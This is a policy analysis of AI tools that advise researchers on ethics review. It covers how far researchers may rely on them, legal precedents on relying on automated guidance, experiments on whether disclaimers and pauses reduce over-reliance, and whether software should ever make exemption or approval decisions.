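The closest existing counterpart to an exemption tool is the Interactive Tax Assistant, run by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky discuss it in *Automated Agencies*, their book on how US agencies automate legal advice. The tool asks a taxpayer multiple-choice questions and then gives a definite answer, such as that an expense is deductible. Zelenak's *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance* describes it as an automated decision tree. The answer can still be wrong, because the questions may leave out a fact that matters.

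In one of Blank and Osofsky's examples, the assistant leads a recent graduate to believe, wrongly, that the cost of an MBA is deductible. In another, it leads a student to believe that she must pay tax on a swimming scholarship, which may not be true. Cauble explains in *Disclaimers* that the graduate can't claim the deduction, even if the tool's answer was the reason for taking the degree. If the student discovers the mistake too late, she gets no extra time to correct her tax return. A researcher who drops a sound method after a false alarm is in a similar position to the student, because no committee rejected the method, so there is no decision to appeal.

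The IRS's *General overview of taxpayer reliance on guidance* confirms that the law determines how much tax someone owes, whatever an IRS web page tells them. But taxpayers who reasonably and in good faith relied on such a page can avoid penalties that allow a "reasonable cause" defence, including those for negligence. It is unclear whether this protects users of the Interactive Tax Assistant. The policy does not mention the assistant, and it describes informal guidance as not applying the law to an individual's facts, whereas the assistant appears to do so. Zelenak reports that Blank and Osofsky think users can't rely on a wrong answer even to avoid a penalty. Cauble thinks a reasonable-cause defence may sometimes be available.

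Taxpayers have stronger protection when they rely on written advice from IRS staff. If a taxpayer asks a specific question in writing, gives accurate and adequate information, and follows a wrong written answer, the IRS must cancel the resulting penalty. The assistant carries a disclaimer that its answers are not advice of this kind, but the disclaimer makes this point by citing a section of the tax code, which Cauble calls cryptic.

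Many people assume they have more protection than they do. In Cauble's 2023 survey, 36% of respondents in one scenario and 49% in another thought a taxpayer misled by the assistant would escape penalties. About half thought someone in the student's position would get extra time.

ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), a recommendation from the body that advises US agencies on procedure, asks agencies to give users a dated written record of their exchange with a tool. If an agency believes it can depart from the tool's answers, it should say so prominently, including in that record. Agencies should also "consider" whether good-faith reliance should be a defence against penalties. Blank and Osofsky had proposed that agencies protect users from penalties when they reasonably rely on wrong answers, but ACUS did not adopt this, according to the UNC School of Law's *Automated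 Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025).

People who follow a private company's software have had less success. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) notes that several taxpayers have failed to escape penalties by blaming the software. One taxpayer, Huang, has got further. According to Weaver's *Is Relying on Tax Preparation Software a Defense Against IRS Penalties?*, she followed TurboTax's advice and did not report gifts from her parents abroad, then filed the forms when she learned of the mistake. The penalties peaked at nearly $190,000. Parker Tax Publishing reports that the court let her claim proceed without deciding whether she should win, because her inexperience and the complexity of the rules could together amount to reasonable cause. The ruling suggests that a first-time applicant who followed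 a tool and corrected the error promptly would deserve more leniency than an experienced investigator who did the same.

### Vendors that promise too much

A vendor's advertising can create liability even if no user sues. DoNotPay, a subscription service, called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that the company had not tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer or employed lawyers to check its legal features. The final order requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence (FTC, 2025). The company settled without admitting or denying the charges (ABA Journal, *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*), so no court ruled on them.

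The same reasoning would apply to a vendor that advertised "guaranteed IRB approval" or "as good as a full committee review". The vendor would need evidence for either claim, and no evidence could support a guarantee of someone else's decision. A claim such as "90% of our users get approval" could be true and still mislead if 90% of other applicants also get approval. A vendor could honestly promise a refund after a rejection, because it controls its own refunds, but a subscription refund would not replace a lost grant.

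### When does a disclaimer defeat a claim?

A disclaimer can be a contract term that limits what a user may claim. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada tried to rely on its terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, so the case does not show whether those terms would have protected the airline.

A disclaimer can also be a warning that makes it unreasonable to rely on the tool. Suppose the exemption tool had displayed "Do not start until the IRB office confirms this in writing" next to its answer. That would probably defeat the researcher's claim for the wasted questionnaires, because she started without that confirmation. A general notice that AI makes mistakes would be weaker, since she could not learn from it which answers to doubt or who could confirm them. Aesthetify lost on every point even though it argued that the public knows AI is error-prone and would check the doctors'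 profiles anyway.

An institution can also undermine its own warning, especially if it pushes researchers hard to use the tool. If the report reads "Exempt: you may begin", or the IRB office tells researchers to use the tool instead of emailing staff, relying on it is probably still reasonable despite small print at the bottom of the page.

Disclaimers do little to limit claims by people who never saw them. If the nurses' answers leak, a nurse keeps any claim she may have against the researcher or the university, even if the researcher clicked "I understand". The committee also doesn't need a disclaimer to protect its power to decide. The Supreme Court ruled against Richmond without considering whether anyone had warned him that the advice might be wrong.

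### What an institution can promise

An institution that offers a tool can choose in advance how far researchers may rely on it. It has roughly three options, which would work like this if the tool wrongly told the researcher that her survey was exempt:

| Policy | What happens to the researcher | Who bears the cost of the error |
|---|---|---|
| No reliance | She must stop and apply for review, and may face a sanction | The researcher |
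| Protection from sanction | She must stop and apply, but the university does not punish her | Mostly the researcher, who loses time |
| Binding answer on stated facts | The survey counts as exempt if she described it accurately | Possibly the nurses, who have less protection |

A no-reliance policy is the simplest, and it suits an untested tool. But it is hard to defend punishing a researcher for relying on a tool that her own university told her to use. A university that chooses this policy should at least follow ACUS and announce the policy in the tool's report.

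When an institution's own tool gives wrong advice, the best default seems to be to protect the researcher who relied on it from sanction. The committee keeps its full power to stop the study, and participants lose none of their protection. The Supreme Court's worry about the cost of liability hardly applies, because the university pays no compensation. The IRS's rule for written advice suggests protecting the researcher only if she described the study accurately, kept the report and followed it in good faith. She should also have to stop as soon as the office corrects the answer. The university should keep a record of every run. A language model may answer differently when asked again, so a researcher could otherwise repeat the question until the tool answered "exempt" and save only that report.

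This protection would cover only the university's sanctions. It could not bind a funder, a journal or a federal regulator. The Keystone researchers had to stop collecting data even though a real IRB had called their study exempt.

A binding answer would give researchers the most certainty. It is easiest to defend when the result follows from a few fixed facts, and in 2015 US regulators proposed presuming that a federal exemption tool's result was correct if the researcher had entered accurate information. Making an answer such as "ready for approval" binding would be much harder to justify, because the committee must make its own findings about risk and consent. Even for exemptions, the university would need to be able to withdraw a wrong answer before more nurses took part. It could still let the researcher keep the responses she had already collected, as long as keeping them put nobody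 at further risk.

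## What limits should users be told, and do warnings work?

Whatever an institution decides about reliance, it has to tell researchers before they act on a report. They also need to know the tool's other limits. A complete notice would cover nine points:

- the tool has no power to approve a study;
- following its advice does not guarantee approval (a no-guarantee statement);
- which documents and issues the tool checked, and which it did not;
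- which country's rules it applied, and which version of the institution's policies;
- how often it was wrong in tests;
- whether a second run could give a different answer;
- what happens to confidential text;
- whom to ask about a doubtful answer;
- researchers must not start before they have a determination.

### Notices now in use

Grohmann warns EthicAlly's users in two places. On the web page, users read that the app "can make mistakes" and that they should always seek advice from their own ethics committee "or equivalent". Each report opens with a longer disclaimer that an AI wrote the review, that the AI may miss "nuanced cultural, contextual, or novel ethical considerations", and that the report can't replace IRB approval. In a separate data notice, users read that their proposal goes to Anthropic and that neither Anthropic nor the app keeps it afterwards. Grohmann's no-guarantee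 statement is in the paper about EthicAlly, where few users will see it.

App State gives a shorter, more practical warning. It tells researchers that its proofreading tool "does not replace the official IRB review process" and that they need an approval or exemption from the IRB office "before research procedures can begin". The announcement also includes the office's email address for questions about the feedback.

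NIH's *Decision Tool* is a questionnaire that helps researchers determine whether a project is human-subjects research and might be exempt, a question they also ask chatbots. NIH warns against using it as "the sole determination of exemption". That wording is looser than App State's, because a researcher who used the tool and also asked a colleague might think that was enough. OHRP's 2016 decision charts carry a similar caution against treating them as "substitutes for consulting the regulations".

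The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) lists several AI tools for researchers on one page. The university warns there that text from its protocol-drafting tool "may be incomplete, inaccurate, or missing context". It also promises that anything researchers enter into another tool, which helps them find the right type of review, stays on the university's systems. The page has no warning for a third tool, IRBY, which checks the whole application and its attachments for gaps.

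Northeastern University warns that its "pre-review" prompt is especially prone to hallucination. None of the other four institutions tells users which output to trust least. Northeastern also tells researchers to avoid AI platforms that might reuse their ideas or claim ownership of them.

The table shows which of the nine points these pages cover. The tools themselves may display further notices.

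| Limit | EthicAlly | App State | NIH | UAB | Northeastern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No power to approve | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| No guarantee | No | No | No | No | No |
| What it did and did not check | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Rules and policy version | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Measured error rate | No | No | No | No | No |
| Change between runs | No | No | Not relevant | No | No |
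| Confidential text | Yes | No | Not relevant | Partly | Yes |
| Whom to ask | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Do not start yet | No | Yes | No | No | No |

None of the five includes a no-guarantee statement or an error rate. Hardly anyone has measured error rates, but an institution could at least admit that.

App State's notice is probably the best, because it is the only one that tells researchers not to start. That instruction matters more for EthicAlly, since some of its users have no committee that would stop them. The phrase "or equivalent" doesn't identify anyone those users could ask. Grohmann's own committee and advice service accept outside researchers, so EthicAlly's notice could name both.

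Only NIH identifies which version of the rules its tool applies, the 2018 Common Rule. Local policy matters too, even on small points. Ohio University has found that AI-written consent forms often tell participants to contact "the Ohio University IRB" about their rights, when they should contact the Director of Research Compliance. If a tool listed the policies it had used, a researcher could see that Ohio's were not among them.

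### A disclaimer and a verdict in one report

EthicAlly's report on the surgeon who wanted to interview his own patients begins with the disclaimer that it can't replace IRB approval. The next paragraph calls the study "unacceptable in its current form". The report later calls the study "unapprovable" twice and scores it 5 out of 5 for risk.

Strictly speaking, these statements are compatible, because the disclaimer is about who decides and "unapprovable" is a prediction of what they would decide. The surgeon could believe both and conclude that the committee has the final say and will reject him, so disclaiming authority does not weaken the verdict. A statement that a committee might disagree would weaken it. The disclaimer comes closest to this in its warning that AI reviews may miss things, but that suggests the study has more problems, not that the tool may have been too strict.

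Readers also learn more from the score and the verdict than from the disclaimer. The disclaimer is the same on every report, so it can't help anyone tell a good report from a bad one, whereas the score is specific to the study and looks like a measurement even if it is untested. A low score could be just as misleading. If the nurses' survey scored 1, which the prompt defines as "standard protections adequate", the researcher might well treat the disclaimer as a formality.

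*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a similar conflict between disclaimers and marketing. If an organisation promotes its tool as reliable or already vetted, users have less reason to doubt the output, even when it carries a disclaimer.

The simplest solution is to change the tool's report. Grohmann has already adjusted EthicAlly's tone by instructing the model to use professional language, after it reacted strongly to proposals that reflected harmful bias. A similar instruction could replace words such as "unapprovable" and "exempt" with an objection and a remedy: "A committee may object that patients won't feel free to refuse their own consultant. An independent interviewer would help." The tool could also leave out the score.

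### Do warnings change what people do?

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer and the removal of the verdict in the same experiment. They recruited 400 people in the US online. Each person answered two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong, and answered again.

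One group saw ordinary advice. Another saw the same advice with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", because the AI might not know the full context. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had generated with less certainty. The last group saw the reasoning without the answer. The table gives the results for logic questions where the advice differed from a person's first answer.

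| Version of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 63% |

The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad, but people who saw it still accepted 44% of the wrong advice. The other two changes made people more suspicious of wrong advice, but perhaps of right advice too. Each percentage is based on fewer than about 100 answers and could be off by about ten points.

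None of the three changes significantly improved people's judgement of the advice about the jars. When the advice left out the final figure, 67% of people made any use of good advice, compared with 91% for ordinary advice, probably because they had to finish the calculation themselves. Removing the verdict from an ethics report might do less harm, because the report would still give the reasons, which a researcher needs to fix a problem.

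A randomised trial with medical students was more discouraging. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, found that students who saw that standard warning used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice no differently from students who saw none. The results may differ because Bo and colleagues' disclaimer gave a specific reason to check the advice, whereas the standard warning mentions only mistakes in general. The students had also probably seen the standard warning many times before. Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep working for long.

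Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested different positions for a disclaimer in a small study of 52 people. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them at an average of 3.40 for bold text at the end and 3.26 for a banner at the top, and the differences between positions were not statistically significant. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, so the question can't have measured influence very well. In written comments, some people said they took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the information more because of it.

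Warnings and similar measures can also change what people think of a tool without changing how they use it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people trusted an AI less when the interface linked its claims to evidence in research papers than when they used an ordinary interface, but they relied on its text about as much. The researchers suspect lack of time was part of the reason. Blanchard and colleagues describe a misinformation study in which a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

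Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising. In one of the studies, such descriptions helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. Northeastern's remark about its pre-review prompt is a warning of this kind, though it would be better if it named the errors to look for.

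It also helps if the tool makes its output easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task. An ethics tool could quote the sentence it flags in the consent form, which the researcher can look up in seconds. But citations can increase trust even when they don't support the claim, as the CORA experiment with physicians suggested and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also notes from earlier research.

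Uncertain wording, such as "this may need full review", works best if it reflects how likely the tool is to be right. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged an AI's accuracy better when its explanations matched its real confidence. Nobody knows that confidence yet for ethics tools, so "may" and "probably" in their reports are mostly stylistic.

### Forced pauses

A tool can also slow its users down. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave people 30 problems in a row. For each problem, people answered alone, saw a simulated AI's advice, gave a final answer, learned the correct one and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. A group of 20 doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

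The researchers then tested a pause on people with university degrees answering school science questions, with 30 people in each group. Whenever someone's trust was above 8, the software made them wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice before they could answer. People given the pause relied less on wrong advice and made better decisions.

In a separate experiment, when people's trust was high, the AI gave reasons why it might be wrong, and this cut over-reliance by 10% to 23%. The reasons helped less when the AI gave them every time. In one setting, people with high trust did worse than if they had seen no reasons. A disclaimer on every report may have the same weakness.

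An ethics tool couldn't copy this method directly. The software relied on people reporting their trust after every problem, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably predict trust from behaviour alone. A researcher who uses a tool once a year would provide even less data. The tool could instead pause when over-reliance would do the most harm, such as before it displays a clean report or suggests that a study may be exempt.

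Pauses and similar measures don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three ways of making them think harder all failed to reduce the AI's influence, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Judging risk from a written case is closer to ethics review than answering science questions is, so this failure should probably count for more than the success with the pause.

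*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective of these measures frustrating. A researcher who is tired of the university's tool can paste her proposal into a public chatbot that has no pauses and no information about the university's policies.

### How often do chatbots warn people?

A university can't rely on the underlying model to supply warnings either. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025, three times each. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, not suggestions to see a doctor. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the only 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 0.97% for the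 2025 models, though one of Google's 2024 models still gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions.

A chatbot's caution also seems to depend on who is asking. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health, describing the same cases in the words of a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. Many models answered clinicians as a colleague might in a consultation, but gave caregivers and patients simpler, more hedged advice. A researcher who describes her study in professional language may therefore get less cautious advice from a chatbot than a student would.

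Both teams sent their questions directly to the models, so they did not count notices that a company displays around the chat window. An ethics tool's notice is better placed there, where ordinary software could add it every time. EthicAlly's original prompt instead relies on Claude to copy the disclaimer correctly at the start of every report.

A referral such as "Ask your IRB office" may be more useful than a disclaimer such as "I am not an IRB," because it gives a researcher something to do. The disclaimer mostly repeats what she already knows.

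### Do warnings only shift the blame?

One objection to warnings is that they protect the institution more than the user. One of Northeastern's rules for researchers who use AI is "Own what you submit". If a university tells researchers to verify everything, knowing from the experiments that many won't, the warning may do little except determine who gets the blame. Blanchard and colleagues caution organisations against assuming that a warning will make people check an answer. A general notice also may not protect the university in court.

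Sharma and colleagues take the opposite view, that leaving out disclaimers can lead people to overestimate an AI's authority. This seems likely when an IRB office offers the tool on its own website. But the researchers measured how often disclaimers appeared, not how their absence affected people, so the evidence that omitting them does harm is no stronger than the evidence that warnings help.

Which side is right depends on the content of the notice. The nurses' researcher can't confirm that a tool missed nothing unless she repeats the whole review, so "verify all output" gives her a duty she can't carry out. But she can act at once on "the tool did not see your questionnaire". Only the university knows which documents the tool read, which policies it used and how it did in tests. If the university withholds those facts, it is hard to see how it could fairly blame her for not allowing for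 them.

Warning users about a fault is also a poor substitute for fixing it. If tests show that a tool often wrongly suggests that studies are exempt, the university should block that suggestion until the tool does better, and warn users only about the limits that remain.

### A model notice

This notice is for a fictional tool at a fictional Northfield University. It would appear at the top of every report.

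> Only the Northfield IRB can approve your study or declare it exempt. You may not recruit participants or collect data until the IRB office sends you its decision in writing. Following this report does not guarantee approval. The tool checked your protocol and consent form against US federal rules and Northfield's policies as of 1 October 2026. It did not have your questionnaire. In a test on 200 past proposals, it missed about three in ten of the changes the IRB had required. A second run may raise different points. Northfield keeps your text on its own servers and deletes it after 30 days. If you think the report is wrong, you should call the IRB office on extension 4120 before you change your study.

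The notice opens with who decides. It names the IRB because "human oversight" could also mean a supervisor or a colleague. It mentions exemption because that is where researchers are most likely to mistake a tool's answer for a ruling.

The instruction not to recruit or collect data comes next because starting too early can harm participants before anyone notices the mistake. It lists those two actions because a researcher might not think a phrase such as "begin research" covers a pilot questionnaire.

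The no-guarantee statement is for readers who accept that the IRB decides but assume that a clean report guarantees approval. It gives no reasons because they would make the notice longer without changing what the researcher should do.

The sentence about the protocol and consent form would change with every report. Software should fill in the list of documents and the policy date from its own records, because a language model might include a document it never received. A researcher who returns to an old report can use the date to check whether the policies have changed since.

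For the nurses' survey, the most important fact in the notice may be that the questionnaire is missing, because a nurse could lose her job over her answers to the questions about mistakes. The researcher can fix this in a minute by uploading the questionnaire and running the tool again.

The error rate is invented. Northfield would have to measure its own, and until then the honest wording would be "Nobody has measured how often this tool misses problems." The notice gives the share of problems missed because a researcher with a clean report most needs to know that figure.

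The remark about a second run discourages people from repeating the check until the warnings stop. If tests showed that the tool's reports hardly ever changed from run to run, Northfield could delete the remark.

The sentence about storage should also appear beside the upload button, because researchers see the report only after they have uploaded their text. A tool that sent proposals to an outside company would have to name the company there.

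The last sentence is for researchers who receive an overly harsh report. Current notices mostly guard against trusting a tool too much when its report is favorable. Calling the IRB office might stop a false alarm from ending a sound study, if someone there is available to answer.

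## Should an AI tool ever be given the power to decide?

In September 2015, the US health department and 15 other federal departments and agencies proposed an online tool that could decide whether a study was exempt. The tool would have been a questionnaire, not a language model, but the proposal is the closest precedent for letting software make the final decision in ethics review.

### The federal exemption tool

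Under the agencies' proposal in the Federal Register (2015), a researcher would have answered questions about her study, and the tool would have classified it as exempt or not. Hurley and Avrakotos (2015), in *Unpacking the NPRM*, mention that the tool could also have sent the study to an experienced reviewer. If the answers were accurate, federal agencies would have presumed the result was correct. The agencies called this presumption a "safe harbor" for institutions that relied on the tool.

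Institutions would have been free to ignore the tool or limit who ran it. But a researcher who wanted to exempt her own study would generally have had to use it, because the agencies thought she had a conflict of interest and should not decide without it. HHS expected that researchers would often run the tool themselves and that nobody would review the result. The researcher surveying the nurses could have answered the tool's questions and sent out her survey the same day.

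An earlier version, from 2011, would have required researchers to register exempt studies with their institution, which would have audited a small share of them. Many researchers objected to the extra work, and the agencies dropped both requirements. But they asked the public whether to restore the audit, whether researchers might manipulate their answers to get an exemption, and whether relying on the tool would reduce trust in research.

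The agencies received about 280 comments on this part of the proposal, roughly half of them in favour. The most common complaint was that the tool didn't exist yet, and a large majority of commenters felt unable to respond properly without seeing it (Federal Register, 2017). HHS's own advisory committee, SACHRP, made the same complaint. Hurley and Avrakotos also reported doubts that anyone could build such a tool, since nobody had done so in the decades since the rules first appeared.

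Other commenters worried about researchers' conflicts of interest. With a fixed form, the researcher no longer decides how to apply the rule, but she still chooses how to describe her study. As some commenters replied, she could also mislead an IRB in an ordinary application, but IRB staff can compare her description with her questionnaire, whereas a web form has only her answers.

Some of the questions also called for judgement. Commenters warned that even experienced IRB staff might struggle with such nuanced categories. For the nurses' survey, the researcher would have to judge whether a leak could reasonably damage someone's job prospects, which she can't look up. Celia Fisher, an ethicist whom Hurley and Avrakotos quote, objected to giving such decisions to people with little training in research ethics, because participants would suffer for any mistakes.

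Institutions worried about their own liability. Several commenters doubted that the safe harbor would protect anyone from a lawsuit by an outside party, since only the federal agencies had offered to presume that the tool was right. Some argued that an institution should not be accountable for a determination it took no part in. If the agencies had agreed, a nurse who lost her job after a leak could have complained only to the researcher or to the government department that ran the website.

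The final rule of 2017 left the tool out "at this time". The agencies accepted that people could not comment usefully on a tool they hadn't seen. But they still believed that a well-designed and validated tool could decide whether a study was exempt, and they promised a separate round of public comment if they built one. The rule also left institutions free to choose who makes exemption determinations.

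### A pilot with 542 studies

By then, ten universities were already testing such a tool. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, in which federal agencies and research institutions try to cut paperwork, had launched the pilot in 2014. Researchers answered questions in a short online form, the "wizard", and each university's IRB separately reviewed the same studies. The team that built the wizard describes the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*.

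The pilot covered 542 studies, and researchers needed less than 15 minutes on average. The wizard fully processed only 264 of the studies. It set aside roughly 30% of the total because they involved, for example, children, prisoners or an instructor's own students. It flagged another 120 because the answers suggested that the researcher had misunderstood what "research" or "human subjects" meant.

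The wizard's result matched the IRB's in 81% of the 264 cases. The team reviewed the mismatches and found that in at least 10 the university had applied stricter criteria than the federal rules, and in up to 23 the researcher had misunderstood the exemption categories. They concluded that agreement might have been as high as 94% without these two causes.

It seems fair to set aside the 10 cases, because the wizard may have applied the federal rules correctly. That raises agreement to about 85%. The 23 misunderstandings should still count, because a university that let the wizard decide would get its answers from the same kind of researchers, and their misunderstandings would produce wrong determinations. For such a university, 85% is a better estimate than 94%.

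An agreement rate also does not distinguish between wrongly sending a study to the IRB, which delays the researcher, and wrongly exempting one, which deprives participants of a protection. And high agreement is easy to achieve if most of the studies are exempt.

The pilot was a weak test of whether researchers would cheat. Temple University's *IRB Wizard* instructions called the result unofficial, and researchers entered the wizard's response code in the application they sent to the IRB. They had little reason to distort their answers because staff would read the study anyway.

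The team's main concern was that the wizard did not screen properly for sensitive information in studies that kept identifying details. A version of the nurses' survey that recorded names would have been such a study. The revised wizard refers these studies to the IRB if they ask about drug or alcohol use, sexual behaviour, mental illness, crime, immigration status or personal finances. Mistakes at work are not on that list, so the wizard might still not refer that version of the survey unless the answer to another question led it to do so.

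### Universities that let a form decide

Several American universities now treat a form's result as the final decision. The University of Utah's *Exempt Research* (2025) describes a "guided exemption", in which an algorithm in the university's application system makes the final determination and no IRB reviewer sees the study. It covers certain surveys and interviews with adults and some analyses of existing data. Researchers can't request one, because the system offers it only when their answers suggest that the study may qualify. They can decline the offer and ask for a human reviewer. A study that doesn't qualify goes to ordinary review.

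The University of Michigan similarly lets the lead researcher on some exempt research issue a determination letter, which the system generates from answers to key questions. The IRB does not review these letters, and the study team is responsible for describing the study accurately. Under UC Merced's *SOP for Self Exemption Determination*, the IRB goes further and will not review a study that qualifies under its self-exemption tool.

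These universities leave the harder cases to people. UC Irvine's *Exempt Self-Determination & UROP* lists more than a dozen exceptions, including studies that need a limited review, use medical records, recruit children or undocumented people, or take place abroad. Merced also excludes studies of illegal behaviour "or other sensitive topics". An anonymous version of the nurses' survey could probably get a guided exemption at Utah, but at Merced that would depend on whether mistakes at work count as a sensitive topic.

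A study can be published on the basis of such a result. In *Neuropsychiatric complications and associated management in adolescent and young adult cancer survivors*, Agapito, Ng and colleagues state that their study went through UC Irvine's self-determination process and that they neither needed nor sought ethical approval. They used existing, de-identified data, so the risk to participants was low.

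Without the federal tool, though, these universities have no safe harbor. UC Irvine's *Exempt Self Determination Process and Updated Exempt Protocol Narrative* (2018) tells researchers that the health department has the final say on whether research it conducts or supports is exempt. A researcher can ask staff to confirm the form's result, which would be sensible if a sponsor or journal might question it.

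Other universities have kept the decision with staff. Michigan State University took part in the same pilot as the University of Michigan but does not let researchers determine that their own studies are exempt. Under the University of Oregon's *Exempt Self Assessment Tool Instructions*, researchers use the form for guidance and must wait for the compliance office to confirm the result.

All these systems work from a researcher's answers to set questions, so they are only a partial precedent for a language model that interprets a whole proposal.

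### Four positions on delegation

Ding and colleagues, who built Mirror, are the most willing to automate. They call expedited review "a natural entry point for automation" because they think it depends more on well-defined rules than on deliberation. They also think ethics review is strained because it lacks capacity, which automation could relieve. In expedited mode, however, Mirror produces a compliance report, not an approval letter, so a university could use it and still require a person to approve the study.

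Porsdam Mann and colleagues want AI to support the committee's decisions, with people making the final decision. This position may not last, since one member of the group, Joel Seah, accepts that human participation might eventually almost disappear.

Grohmann would keep AI out of the committee's work and offer it only to researchers before they submit. This is the strictest position on what committees may do, but it allows AI considerable influence on the proposals they receive.

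Hosseini and colleagues would let committees use AI for some checks, but would never let it make a final decision, vote or count towards the quorum. Their main reason is that planning and overseeing research ethically "involve value judgments that should not be outsourced to AI". Taken literally, their rule would also forbid a guided exemption at Utah if the algorithm behind it counts as AI. Whether that would be a good result depends on why people should make the final decision, for which there are usually two kinds of reasons.

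### Arguments that depend on error rates

Many objections to AI in ethics review concern its mistakes. Hosseini and colleagues warn, for instance, that a tool may judge earlier research from public abstracts alone, cite studies that don't exist, or make inappropriate cultural assumptions about participants. These are good reasons for caution now, but they get weaker as models improve. If a tool eventually made fewer serious mistakes than a committee, concern about mistakes would be a reason to use it.

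How much accuracy is enough depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a tool wrongly clears a share *d* more studies than human reviewers would, and saves time *T* on each study. Letting it decide is worthwhile only if

*T* > *d* × *H*

where *H* is the harm from one wrong clearance, measured in the same units as the time.

At the University of Michigan, a review for exemption takes less than a week. Suppose a tool saves a full week on each survey but wrongly clears one more in every 200 than staff would. The university benefits overall if that one wrong clearance does less harm than delaying 200 researchers by a week each. This is plausible for an anonymous survey, because the most likely mistake is that the survey isn't quite anonymous, and the researcher can often fix that by deleting the identifying details.

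Michigan's full board takes four to eight weeks, so a tool that replaced it might save six weeks on the trial of the sleeping drug. With the same extra error rate, the tool would break even if one wrong clearance were as bad as 1,200 weeks of delay. The mistake could kill a healthy nurse, so few people would accept that trade. But if the tool wrongly cleared fewer dangerous trials than the board did, *d* would be negative, and this calculation would favour the tool for this trial as well.

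The formula treats each mistake as separate, which understates the risk of using software. An IRB member who misunderstands a rule affects the studies that member reviews, but a tool that misapplied the same rule would do so at every university that used it until somebody noticed. Hosseini and colleagues also ask what would happen if someone hacked or corrupted an AI that reviews biosafety proposals. Even a tool with a low average error rate could get hundreds of determinations wrong in a single week.

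Better models would only partly solve the problem of dishonest or careless answers. Utah requires researchers to attach their questionnaires even though no reviewer will read them if the system grants the exemption. A language model could check the attachments and flag a supposedly anonymous survey that has a box for the respondent's name, but it couldn't detect a researcher's plan to add the box later.

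### Arguments that better models don't answer

The other reasons for keeping people in charge would still apply to a tool that never made a mistake by its own standards.

One objection is that even an accurate tool would lack legitimacy, the right to make a decision that others must accept, because it wouldn't represent anyone. An IRB includes a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution, partly so that researchers don't decide alone what risks other people may face. Hosseini and colleagues argue that AI can't replace the community members of a biosafety committee, because those members represent the people who live near the laboratory.

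A public process can give software some legitimacy, though. If the 2015 proposal had been adopted after public comment, the exemption tool would have had authority from the agencies that write the rules. That seems sufficient for an anonymous survey, which the rules don't require a committee to consider. But the rules require a diverse board to vote on the drug trial, and a university has no authority to replace that vote with a tool, however good the tool is.

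The argument from value judgements separates the two cases more sharply. Regulators have already made most of the value judgement about anonymous surveys by deciding that, as a class, they carry too little risk to justify a committee's time. A tool that checks whether the nurses' survey collects names only applies that decision. The survey could also qualify for exemption if disclosure could not *reasonably* damage anyone's reputation, but that test leaves some of the judgement to whoever applies it.

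The board has to judge whether the drug trial's possible benefit to tired nurses elsewhere justifies the risk to the nurses taking part, and nobody can make that judgement in advance. Experts can be right or wrong about how often the drug damages the liver, but a larger model couldn't simply give a more accurate answer about how much damage is worth accepting.

Committees may still be inconsistent, defensive or badly informed when they make these judgements, and a model might produce a more careful argument than any member. That is a good reason for a committee to read the model's argument, but a weaker reason to let the model decide. Somebody would still have to choose the values it applied, and that choice might be hidden in a company's training methods or a developer's prompt.

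Somebody must also answer for a determination. A tool can print reasons, but it can't lose a position, face an inquiry or apologise. With the survey, an official could answer for the tool as a whole, roughly as institutions answer for any routine procedure. The official could explain what questions are on the form, how the university tested it and why the university let the result stand.

If a nurse died in the drug trial, the same explanation would seem evasive. Her family would want to know why someone thought the drug was safe enough to give her. An official who had never read the protocol could explain only why the university trusted the software. Board members could at least explain why they thought the drug was safe enough, even if their explanation was inadequate.

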